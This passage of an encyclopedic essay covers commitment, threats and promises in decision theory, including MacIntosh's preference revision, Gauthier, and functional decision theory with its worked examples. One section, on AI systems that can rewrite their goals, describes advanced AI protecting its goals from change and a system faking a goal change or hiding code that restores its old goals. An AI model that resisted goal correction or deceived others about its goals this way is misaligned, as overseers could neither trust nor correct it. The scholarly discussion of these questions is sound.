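The buyer's disposition can no longer have the same effect at the third step as at the first, even though the buyer has discovered nothing unexpected in between. The same argument applies to the defender, whose disposition to retaliate is worth having before an attack but only leaves it 20 worse off afterwards. MacIntosh argues that it also applies to the second theory, because once the goods have arrived the buyer can form a new intention not to pay, and acting on that intention leaves it better off than never having formed it. Both theories then give the same advice as the standard view.

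One possible reply is that the buyer should adopt a disposition it cannot later drop. MacIntosh accepts that the seller would then ship. But the buyer would be forced to pay, as an automatic machine forces a defender to retaliate, whereas Gauthier wanted to show that the buyer could pay freely and for good reason. His test would also still require the buyer to drop a disposition it could not drop.

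Another reply is that the buyer should choose the disposition that is best overall and not keep asking which is best now. MacIntosh answers that "overall" can only mean "from now on". Before delivery, the best disposition from then on is one the buyer will keep, but after delivery it is one that lets the buyer refuse to pay.

Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that an agent whose commitments would revert never had the most advantageous way of deliberating. Others would know that its commitments were empty, so it would gain nothing from them.

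This reply has some force, because the third step assumes that the buyer is entitled to choose its disposition again after delivery. Gauthier's 1994 rule does not call for a new choice. Under the rule, the buyer compares paying with never having promised, and by that comparison it should pay. But Gauthier justified the rule by its benefits to an agent with the buyer's aims, and after delivery, dropping the rule serves those aims better. He must therefore explain why the buyer should keep judging the matter as it did before the seller shipped. Defenders of functional decision theory, which resembles his view, must explain this too.

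MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that the best way of deliberating would not reconsider a commitment once it is made. But he argues that an agent cannot deliberate this way while its aims stay the same, because those aims will always give it a reason to reconsider once the commitment has brought the benefit it was made for. He concludes that the agent's aims have to change, so that the buyer wants to pay by the time the goods arrive.

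## The view that the agent must change what it wants

Gauthier tried to change how an agent deliberates without changing its preferences. MacIntosh proposes changing the preferences and keeping the standard view of deliberation, on which an agent should always do what best serves its preferences. He argues that in situations like the deterrence game, an agent's preferences give it a reason to replace them. A defender who cares only about its payoff should come to want revenge on anyone who attacks it. If attacked, it would then most want to retaliate, and a challenger who knew this would stay away.

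MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, notes that Kavka, Lewis and the economist Amartya Sen had briefly suggested versions of this idea. MacIntosh had also argued that Gauthier's conclusions made most sense if the dispositions he described were really preferences. Gauthier insisted that his proposal was different and could stand on its own.

### The argument for changing preferences

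Applied to the deterrence game, the argument runs as follows.

1. An act is rational only if it best serves the preferences the agent has when it acts.
2. An intention is rational only if the intended act would be rational.
3. Sincerely intending to retaliate would serve the defender's present preferences, because it would probably prevent an attack.
4. While it has those preferences, the defender cannot rationally form this intention, because retaliating would cost it 20 and gain it nothing.
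5. If it preferred retaliating to yielding after an attack, it could rationally form the intention and later act on it.
6. Having that preference would therefore serve its present preferences better than keeping them would, so it should change.

The first two steps belong to the standard view. The last step is new because it applies to preferences a test that philosophers normally apply only to acts. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, says that a set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not do more to bring about what the first set favours.

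His example is a person who has many marbles and is tired of guarding them from you. You have none and want as many as possible. The owner offers you five if you come to want exactly five, because you would then stop trying to steal the rest. If you keep wanting as many as possible, you get none. Your wish for as many marbles as possible is therefore a reason to give up that wish.

People often acquire new preferences because of old ones. A student who wants to go to graduate school comes to want good grades, and someone who likes Fellini's films wants to see a film after learning that he made it. In these cases, what the person comes to want either leads to something they already wanted or is an instance of it. The marble case is different because you gain from having the new preference, whether or not you ever act on it. MacIntosh admits that this is where "intuition balks".

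### Why the agent does not change back

Unlike Gauthier's buyer, a buyer who has come to want to pay has no reason to change its mind once the goods arrive. Going back to its old preferences would leave it 30 richer, but it now cares more about paying than about the 30. MacIntosh concludes that this solves the reversion problem, because however often the agent reconsiders, it will judge by its new preferences and decide to keep them.

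MacIntosh allows two exceptions. An agent can change its preferences again if doing so would serve its new preferences. It can also withdraw its commitment if it finds that it was wrong to think the commitment could influence the other side. For instance, a defender might learn that its attacker was a fanatic whom no threat could have made less likely to attack. He thinks the defender would then have no reason to retaliate, because it had come to want revenge only on attackers whom its threat could have influenced.

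That second exception could undermine the threat. If the threat deterred every ordinary challenger, only fanatics would attack. The defender would then assume every attacker was a fanatic and never retaliate, so an ordinary challenger who realised this could safely attack. The threat remains credible only if ordinary challengers sometimes attack despite it, perhaps by mistake, and the defender is willing to retaliate when it cannot tell whether an attacker is a fanatic.

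### How much the preferences must change

According to MacIntosh, Kavka and Lewis both worried that an agent's other preferences might outweigh a newly acquired preference for retaliation, in which case the agent should not retaliate. MacIntosh answers that the agent must revise its whole ranking of outcomes, so that retaliation comes first after an attack and avoiding harm comes first at all other times.

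The payoffs of the deterrence game determine how much the defender's preferences must change. Let v be the extra value the defender comes to place on retaliating after an attack.

| | v = 0 | v = 15 | v = 25 | v = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, defender yields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | -20 | -5 | 5 | 110 |
| What the defender does if attacked | Yields | Yields | Retaliates | Retaliates |
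| What the defender would like best | Peace | Peace | Peace | An attack |

Kavka and Lewis's doubt applies to the second column, where the defender has some taste for revenge but not enough to act on it. Retaliation becomes the better choice when v is above 20. Above 120, the defender enjoys revenge so much that it would rather be attacked than live in peace, and it might try to provoke an attack. Its original preferences would never have favoured raising v that far.

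Even a v between 20 and 120 has a drawback. By its old preferences, a defender that will retaliate loses 120 if it is attacked, so it should be willing to spend up to 120 to prevent an attack. By its new preferences, it loses only 120 - v. If v is 25, that loss is 95, so the defender would refuse to spend 100 on a wall that would stop an otherwise certain attack, even though its old preferences would favour building it. It should therefore acquire only slightly more taste for revenge than it needs.

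That becomes difficult when retaliating greatly lowers the defender's payoff. If it lowered the payoff by 10,000 instead of 20, v would have to lie between 10,000 and 10,100. A one per cent error could leave the defender either unwilling to retaliate or hoping for an attack.

The defender can avoid this difficulty by acquiring an aversion to yielding instead of a taste for revenge. If yielding after an attack is as bad for it as losing 25, it will retaliate and lose 20 instead. However strong the aversion, the defender would not welcome an attack, because an attack would still leave it with -20 at best. It would still give up as much as 120 to prevent one. The aversion works like the bond of 25, except that the penalty is part of the defender's own preferences, so there is no bondholder to bribe into cancelling it.

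In the promise game, the buyer must dislike not paying by more than 30, just as a bond would have to exceed 30. A liking for paying would be riskier, because a buyer that valued the act of paying at 31 would spend 30 on goods worth only 10 to it in order to pay.

Too strong a distaste can also do harm if it covers failures that the buyer cannot help. Suppose there is a three per cent chance that the buyer's bank will collapse and the payment will fail. With a distaste of 31, the trade is still worth making. With a distaste of 1,000, its expected value is 0.97 × 20 - 0.03 × 950, or about -9, so the buyer turns down a trade that its old preferences would have favoured.

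### The charge that rival theories contradict themselves

MacIntosh also argues that every rival theory leads to contradictory advice. Suppose the defender can visit a hypnotist who would make it want to retaliate. On the standard view, the defender should go, because the visit would probably prevent an attack. But on that view it is also irrational to intend an act that goes against one's aims, and the visit would leave the defender with such an intention. MacIntosh infers that, on the same view, the defender should not go.

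MacIntosh thinks the same is true of Gauthier's second theory, which rules out threats, and even of the first, because the reversion problem keeps it from justifying retaliation. To remove the contradiction, a theory has to either allow the useful intention or stop telling agents to serve their aims. MacIntosh prefers to allow the intention, since agents who can make threats and promises can expect to do better. But he agrees with Gauthier that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Retaliation itself therefore has to become rational, and he thinks only a change of preferences can make it so.

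He argues that even if no such hypnotist exists, a rival theory is false if it would contradict itself about a merely possible act. He also considers the reply that theories of rationality are sets of instructions, which can conflict without being false, as many philosophers believe moral duties can. He answers that an agent still cannot follow instructions both to go and not to go.

The argument depends on the assumption that if an intention would be irrational, it is also irrational to do anything that would give one that intention. A supporter of the standard view can reject this assumption. If someone offers you a million dollars to take a pill that will make you believe the Earth is flat, you have a good reason to take it, even though the belief will be irrational. These judgments are consistent because taking the pill and holding the belief have to meet different standards. The defender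 can visit the hypnotist for the same kind of reason. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* also defends standard rational choice theory against the charge that people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they would by following some other theory.

If a hypnotist is available, the standard view and MacIntosh's theory lead to the same behaviour. The defender visits the hypnotist, comes to want revenge, and retaliates if attacked, doing what it most wants at each step. Without a hypnotist, the defender is unlucky on the standard view, but MacIntosh thinks it is irrational if its preferences do not change anyway.

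### Whether preferences can change on demand

MacIntosh argues that a rational agent would not need a hypnotist to change its preferences. He imagines people whose preferences change automatically whenever the change would help bring about what they wanted before. These people always do what serves their current preferences, and they can make threats and promises that others cannot. He sees nothing irrational about them, and thinks it would be irrational for them to give up this ability.

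He compares them with people whose beliefs change when they see new evidence, or who want to do something as soon as they see that it will get them what they want. Neither change requires a pill. If reason also requires a change of preference, a fully rational agent will simply undergo it.

The comparison with belief also supports the opposite conclusion. Beliefs respond to evidence, and someone who changed their beliefs whenever different ones were more useful would be reasoning badly. Kavka thought intentions were like beliefs in this respect. MacIntosh can answer that preferences are different. He is arguing against people who accept Hume's view that we can reason about how to get what we want but not about what to want. On that view, a preference can't be factually wrong, so usefulness may be the only standard for judging it.

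Whether people's preferences actually change in this way is a separate question. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, argue that what people want can change fundamentally, and not only because they have learned more about how to get what they want. They mention a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. But such cases do not show that people start wanting something because wanting it would be useful.

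Upbringing may be a closer case. MacIntosh describes small children as selfish, dependent on adults and bad at hiding what they want. Their parents withhold trust and treats until they can see that the children care about fairness for its own sake, and in time the children do. This suggests that people's motives can change under pressure from others who can see them, though the change takes years and the children do not choose it. Adults who cannot change their motives at will may still be able to do so indirectly, and MacIntosh suggests pills, hypnotherapy, a course of rewards, or "hanging out with the wrong or the right people". These methods are slow or unreliable, and a defender who expects an attack tomorrow may not have time for them.

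### Working for what one will no longer want

In a second version of the marble example, the owner will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and will then force you to keep them. If you agree, you will get the marbles you now want, but by then you will wish you had none. It seems strange to choose a future you know you will dislike.

MacIntosh accepts the result and thinks others should too. He points out that people buy life insurance and write wills for the sake of what happens after they die, when they can no longer want it. If it were rational to pursue only what one will still want when it happens, buying life insurance would be irrational. He therefore distinguishes getting what one wanted from enjoying it. A rational agent aims to get what it wants, and cares about enjoying it only if enjoyment is part of what it wants.

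The insurance example shows that a preference can guide action even if the agent will no longer have it when the result arrives, but not that an agent may ignore preferences it expects to have later. On the second point, MacIntosh argues that a man who would rather spend money on films now, but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house, cannot choose by both preferences at once, because he would have to rank each option above the other. But people often give some weight to each of their conflicting wishes, and the man could do the same with his present and future preferences.

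This objection has less force in the deterrence game. If the threat works, the defender gets 100 and is as pleased with it as it would have been before its preferences changed. If the threat fails, the defender carries it out and prefers the outcome to yielding, although its old preferences rank that outcome last.

A more radical change may raise the question of whether the agent survives it. MacIntosh imagines that the evil empire will attack Christ's followers unless Christ acquires the values of Dr Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. He argues that Christ would survive the change because Christ would have reached his new values by reasoning from his old ones, much as people change their beliefs in response to evidence. If someone had instead wiped Christ's brain and installed Strangelove's values, Christ might be gone. Whether he survives may not matter for his purposes, since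 he wants as little harm as possible and the threat would serve that aim either way.

### Bad faith and moral aims

If Christ began by seeing that killing is terrible, he would still have the same evidence of this after he became willing to retaliate. He would have learned only that it would be useful to feel differently. Many philosophers would call it bad faith to give up an aim, especially a moral one, for that reason.

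MacIntosh replies that there is no aim that a rational agent must always keep. For any aim, he says, one can imagine a situation in which the agent can best advance it by becoming willing to act against it in some unlikely event. An agent that had to keep the aim would then have to become willing, because this advances the aim, and also refuse to become willing. He concludes that the aim itself must change, and that an agent that changes it for this reason is acting in good faith, because it is doing what the aim requires.

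He distinguishes the facts that make something good or bad from whether a particular agent has reason to respond to them. Retaliation would still cause enormous and pointless suffering, but after the change that suffering would no longer give the agent a reason to hold back. He adds that the agent need not become "a total monster", because it can still try to prevent all harms except those it had to threaten.

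This argument applies the charge of contradiction to morality, and it has the same weakness as before. A moral theory can tell people not to become willing to kill without telling them to do whatever will make them comply most often. MacIntosh considers someone who aims to minimise harm but never by intending to cause it. He imagines a demon who will make her break this rule at once unless she does something that leaves her ready to break it later, if some unlikely event occurs. He thinks she must do this, because she has a duty to comply as often as possible. But many people who accept such a rule think it forbids them to break it now, even to prevent more violations later, so they would not accept the duty that creates the contradiction.

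### AI systems that can rewrite their goals

Humans may not be able to choose their preferences, but a computer program might be able to edit its own. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the reason with a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If it considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks, it will judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, so it will almost always keep the goal it has. Once MacIntosh's defender wants revenge, the same reasoning stops it from changing back.

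Bargaining is an exception to the general rule that an AI system has reason to preserve its goals. Omohundro suggested that a system might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the system itself, and reveal this to an opponent, who might then decide not to attack. A system could also make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Miller and colleagues describe a system that wants Alice to treat it well but cannot make her a credible promise or threat. It would do better to let her see it change its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word.

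They think such a change would usually make sense only if the system expected it to serve its old goals, cared how others would treat it, and had goals that others could at least partly observe. A system far more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to change its goals. A more intelligent system might see different reasons for changing its goals, so they present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

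The power to edit one's goals can also make an agent harder to trust. A buyer that cheats normally loses its good reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that a system could cheat and then win back trust by giving itself a strong dislike of cheating. Such a system would therefore have less to lose by cheating the first time, and others would know this.

A system would do better still if others wrongly believed it had changed, or if it really changed but hid a program that would later restore its old goals. The reversion problem returns here, because before delivery the buyer would best serve its old preferences by adopting a wish to pay that disappears once the seller ships. Under MacIntosh's theory, the promise is credible only if the seller can see that the wish will last.

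Even an honest change can end badly by the standard of the original goals. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker become allies, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a third, more powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maker chose both changes, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

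The agent could have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only if it also acquired a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. But its ally would have trusted it less if its new interest in thumbtacks had come with conditions that made it easy to remove. MacIntosh's theory does not require this protection. Once an agent's preferences have changed, the old ones no longer affect its decisions, so it has to foresee the danger before the first change.

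New goals may also affect situations they were not meant for. Suppose a system makes itself strongly dislike giving in to blackmail, so that nobody will try it. Miller and colleagues doubt that the system could define blackmail precisely enough. A demand for $80 out of a shared $100 looks much like blackmail, a demand for $50 looks fair, and a barista who refuses to hand over a $3.95 coffee without payment is only doing business. If the definition were too broad, the system might refuse to pay an enemy to change sides even when the deal was clearly worthwhile.

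Miller and colleagues say that the choice between causal and functional decision theory probably matters in cases such as blackmail, but they do not pursue the question. Their argument assumes that a system with unchanged goals would give in to a believable blackmailer and would break a promise if keeping it would set back those goals. If the system's reasoning instead led it to refuse the blackmailer and keep the promise, it would not need to change its goals for these purposes.

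## The view that choosing a policy is enough: functional decision theory

On MacIntosh's account, the agent's preferences change so that it most prefers to follow through. Under functional decision theory, the agent keeps its preferences and asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, whereas under CDT it would ask which act would have the best effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Soares and Levinstein (2017) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a philosophy conference, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a version of that paper under the same title in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

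FDT grew out of two earlier theories. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the forum Less Wrong. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it received its current information, so it does not abandon a plan when it learns how part of it turned out. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010, an agent treats its choice as the result of an abstract computation that may also take place elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the works that explored similar ideas.

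### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. They agree because they are computing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. The possibility that one calculator is faulty weakens the connection between the displays but does not remove it.

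Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, a different display would have led to a different note. Things that match only by coincidence don't depend on each other. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A good predictor resembles the second calculator. A challenger who models how the defender makes decisions to predict its response to an attack is doing roughly the same computation that the defender will do after an attack. The forecast comes before the response, but the two can match without any signal traveling back in time.

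The simplest illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent notes that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent does not treat "I defect and my twin cooperates" as a possibility, because one procedure produces both choices. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

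### The decision rule

Both theories tell an agent to maximise its expected utility. They differ in what the agent imagines changing when it compares its options.

- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operation sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT's graph shows only causes and effects, while FDT's also shows logical connections, such as the one between two calculators.

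Soares and Levinstein summarize how FDT differs from CDT with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent sets the variable for its physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of its decision procedure, and both its act and other people's forecasts of the act change to match.

The formulas also differ in how they treat observations, which matters more for threats and promises. A CDT defender that sees an attack rules out every possibility in which no attack came. An FDT defender treats the attack as an input to its decision procedure. It chooses what the procedure should return for that input by working out what would follow from each answer, including how likely the challenger would have been to attack. So it can count the benefits of peace in favour of retaliating even after it has been attacked.

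Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy that specifies an act for every possible observation. They use the simpler formula because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

FDT and CDT give the same advice when nobody predicts or copies the agent. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) notes that an FDT agent usually behaves much like a CDT agent.

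FDT also differs from *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent should take the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the house has termites sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. It only changes the circumstances in which she gets letters, so she should refuse under both CDT and FDT.

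### Keeping a promise: Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after Derek Parfit has almost the same structure as the promise game. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot make her pay, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

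A traveller who follows CDT will not pay, because once she is in town, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there.

An FDT traveller compares the two outputs her decision procedure could give once she is in town, which are to pay the driver or to refuse. Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, both for travellers who would pay and for those who would refuse.

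| Output of her procedure in town | Chance of a lift | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 |
| Do not pay | 1% | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |

She therefore pays. So much is at stake that paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time. The promise game requires a better predictor. If the seller ships whenever it predicts payment and is right with probability *k*, a policy of paying is worth 20*k* to the buyer and a policy of cheating is worth 50(1 - *k*). Paying is better when *k* is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

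FDT avoids MacIntosh's reversion problem. Gauthier's buyer changes its mind when it reconsiders after delivery, but an FDT buyer reaches the same decision however often it reconsiders. Even with the goods in its warehouse, it reasons that if its procedure returned "do not pay", the seller would probably have foreseen this and kept the goods, so it still decides to pay.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for paying starts from precommitment. A CDT agent who knew in advance that it would meet the driver would gladly bind itself to pay. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act, predictably, as though one had. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without having to bind itself. They add that CDT tells an agent to rewrite itself, given the chance, so that it no longer uses CDT in future problems. They doubt that a correct theory of rational choice would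 recommend its own replacement, though some causal decision theorists accept that it might.

The argument moves from the claim that it is rational to bind oneself to pay to the claim that it is rational to pay. This resembles Gauthier's move from a rational intention to a rational act, and Lewis's reply can be made here too. Binding oneself in the desert gets one a lift, while paying in town costs $1,000 and causes nothing good. Someone who thinks only effects matter can therefore approve of binding oneself but not of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the argument from precommitment gets its force from a separate argument about utility.

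The argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. Most FDT travellers reach the town, while most CDT travellers die in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone, whatever decision theory they favour, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's own good.

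A causal decision theorist can reply that the driver rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair only if it rewards or punishes agents for how they reach their decisions. The driver cares only whether the traveller will pay, not why, so anyone can get the lift by being someone who pays. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

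They measure success by the average utility an agent would get if it faced the problem repeatedly. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers on the subject, including Levinstein and Soares, often say that one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander proposes a measure based on what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow a given theory. The choice of measure matters here because travellers who would pay do better among all those who meet the driver, while those who don't pay are $1,000 richer among those who have already reached the town.

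### Resisting a threat: mechanical blackmail

The same reasoning can lead an agent to ignore a threat. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so her threat is credible, as it would be with an automatic machine for retaliation. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

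A CDT victim that receives the blackmail letter pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this and therefore sends the letter. An FDT victim reasons that if its decision procedure output "refuse" in response to a letter, the blackmailer would have predicted this and not sent one. It therefore refuses, and if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the victim never receives a letter.

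Suppose instead that, with probability *e*, the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a victim who would refuse. A victim with a policy of refusing then loses $1,000,000 with probability *e*. One with a policy of paying always gets a letter and loses $1,000. Refusing is therefore better when 1,000,000*e* is less than 1,000, or when *e* is below 0.1 per cent.

| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying | What an FDT agent does |
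|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09 per cent. They also say the agent should pay if the rate is 0.011 per cent, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.

If the blackmailer is fallible, an FDT agent will occasionally receive a real letter, know that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and still refuse to pay, losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Critics consider this plainly irrational. The agent's defence is that the same policy usually keeps letters from coming.

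More generally, if the blackmailer demands D and threatens a loss of L, refusing is better when *e* is below D/L. A blackmailer can therefore profit from an FDT agent by demanding less than *e* times L. If she is wrong about one refuser in a thousand, she can get nearly $1,000 by threatening a loss of $1,000,000, but an FDT agent will refuse a demand for $2,000.

The calculation also assumes that people who refuse receive far fewer letters than people who pay. If the blackmailer sent the program to everyone without trying to predict their responses, *e* would be 1, and an FDT agent would pay. A commenter on the Less Wrong post *Iran and FDT* complains that people often describe FDT as a rule never to give in to threats. The commenter says an FDT agent refuses only when the other side can simulate it well and acts on the result, which almost never happens.

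### Making threats

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss making credible contracts and resisting extortion but say little about making threats, though their formula doesn't rule threats out. In the deterrence game, an FDT defender compares a policy of retaliating against attacks with a policy of yielding to them. Suppose the challenger always attacks a defender that would yield, and has probability *r* of attacking one that would retaliate. Yielding is then worth 0 and retaliating is worth 100 - 120*r*, the same calculation that justified making the threat, so retaliating is the better policy when *r* is below five sixths.

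A CDT defender can use this calculation only before an attack, to decide whether to post a bond, while an FDT defender can also use it afterwards. If the challenger attacks anyway, the FDT defender retaliates and gets -20, although yielding would have given it 0. It retaliates because it is choosing between policies, and the policy of retaliating has the higher expected payoff. It still prefers 0 to -20 and has not come to value revenge.

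FDT therefore matches Gauthier's first theory on failed threats, but not his second. It also allows promises that benefit an agent only on average, such as the buyer's promise to pay whether or not the goods arrive. It even allows threats that Gauthier called apocalyptic, if they are likely enough to work. If retaliating lowered the defender's payoff by 10,000, the policy would be worth 100 - 10,100*r*, so an FDT defender would adopt it, and carry it out, if *r* was below about one per cent.

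All of this assumes that the challenger's choice depends on the defender's actual policy. Let *y* be the chance of an attack if the defender would yield. Yielding is then worth 100(1 - *y*), and retaliating is the better policy only if *r* is less than five sixths of *y*, which means that being willing to retaliate has to reduce the chance of an attack by more than a sixth.

| Chance of attack if the defender would yield | Chance of attack if it would retaliate | Value of yielding | Value of retaliating |
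|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 98.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | -8 |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 64 |

In the last row, the challenger is no less likely to attack a defender that would retaliate than one that would yield. It might be judging by the defender's speeches or the size of its army, neither of which shows what the defender would do if attacked. An FDT defender would then yield, as a CDT defender would. If speeches alone are enough to deter the challenger, an FDT defender that can bluff will threaten to retaliate without intending to do so.

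A similar question arises in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. An agent following FDT takes only the closed box, while one following CDT takes both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also considers an impersonal version in which the prediction is the same for every participant. Similarly, a challenger who made a single forecast for all defenders would not be responding to any one defender's policy.

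A threat can also fail because the challenger has a policy of ignoring threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's view that an agent gains by being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not by being able to respond to threats. Against a challenger with this policy, *r* is close to 1 and the defender should not make threats. But the challenger's policy may depend on a forecast of the defender's, and FDT does not settle which of them should adapt to the other.

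### Supposing the impossible

The main technical objection to FDT is that it requires agents to reason about impossible situations. The traveller asks what would happen if her procedure returned "pay" and what would happen if it returned "do not pay". But her procedure is a mathematical function, which can have only one output for a given input. If that output is "pay", then "do not pay" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from something impossible a *counterpossible*, and they have no agreed way to tell which counterpossibles are true.

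Pearl showed how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, and their formula takes the graph as given. Soares and Levinstein add that FDT needs a way to measure how similar two algorithms are, since most predictors will run only an approximation of the agent's procedure.

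The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the original paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. The false assumption that the traveller's procedure returns "do not pay" would therefore imply both that the driver leaves her in the desert and that the driver takes her to town. He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay consistent under such an assumption, because an agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic is certain of facts that rule it out.

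He also asks whether an agent that imagines its procedure giving a different output in one problem should hold the procedure's outputs in other problems fixed. This matters for commitment because, if it should not, a defender that imagines yielding to an attack might also have to imagine breaking its promises. It could then retaliate to protect the benefits of being trusted in trade, even if retaliation did nothing to deter attacks.

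Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true. An FDT agent's task is also narrower than reasoning about impossibilities in general, since it only needs to know how a different output would change other people's predictions. They also argue that CDT has the same problem. It requires a deterministic agent, which can take only one act, to imagine taking others and to imagine that a perfect predictor would then have been wrong.

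The comparison with mathematicians is limited. A mathematician who asks what would follow if a conjecture were false does not yet know whether it is false, but an FDT agent may be almost certain what its procedure will return and still have to imagine it returning something else. This is not much of a practical obstacle in simple cases, since a driver who could read the traveller correctly would obviously have read her differently if her procedure had returned something else. The problem is more serious when the predictor's model of the agent is rough, because what it would have predicted then depends on which features of the agent the model captures.

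Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossible supposition. The traveller could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who doesn't pay, which is false but possible, because she could have been running a different procedure. Kocurek, who favours CDT, develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He argues that impossible suppositions are necessary only for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would remain certain even while imagining a different output. People rarely know their own decision procedures that well, but an AI system that can read its own source code might.

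Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and decided it would not help, because the agent would also have to imagine every predictor of its real procedure making a different prediction. That is a good objection in the case of the twin, who would still have been running the old procedure if the agent had been running another. It is less convincing in the case of the driver, who examines the traveller directly and would have found whatever procedure she was running. Most threats and promises are addressed to someone trying to predict one particular agent, so they may not require the agent to imagine anything impossible.

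Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents that do need impossible suppositions, though the best solution remains open. One approach is to imagine that the words of the supposition mean something different, rather than that mathematics itself is different. The theorist can then describe the agent's probabilities in ordinary logic without contradiction. But some reinterpretations are more reasonable than others, and Kocurek leaves open how an agent should choose between them.

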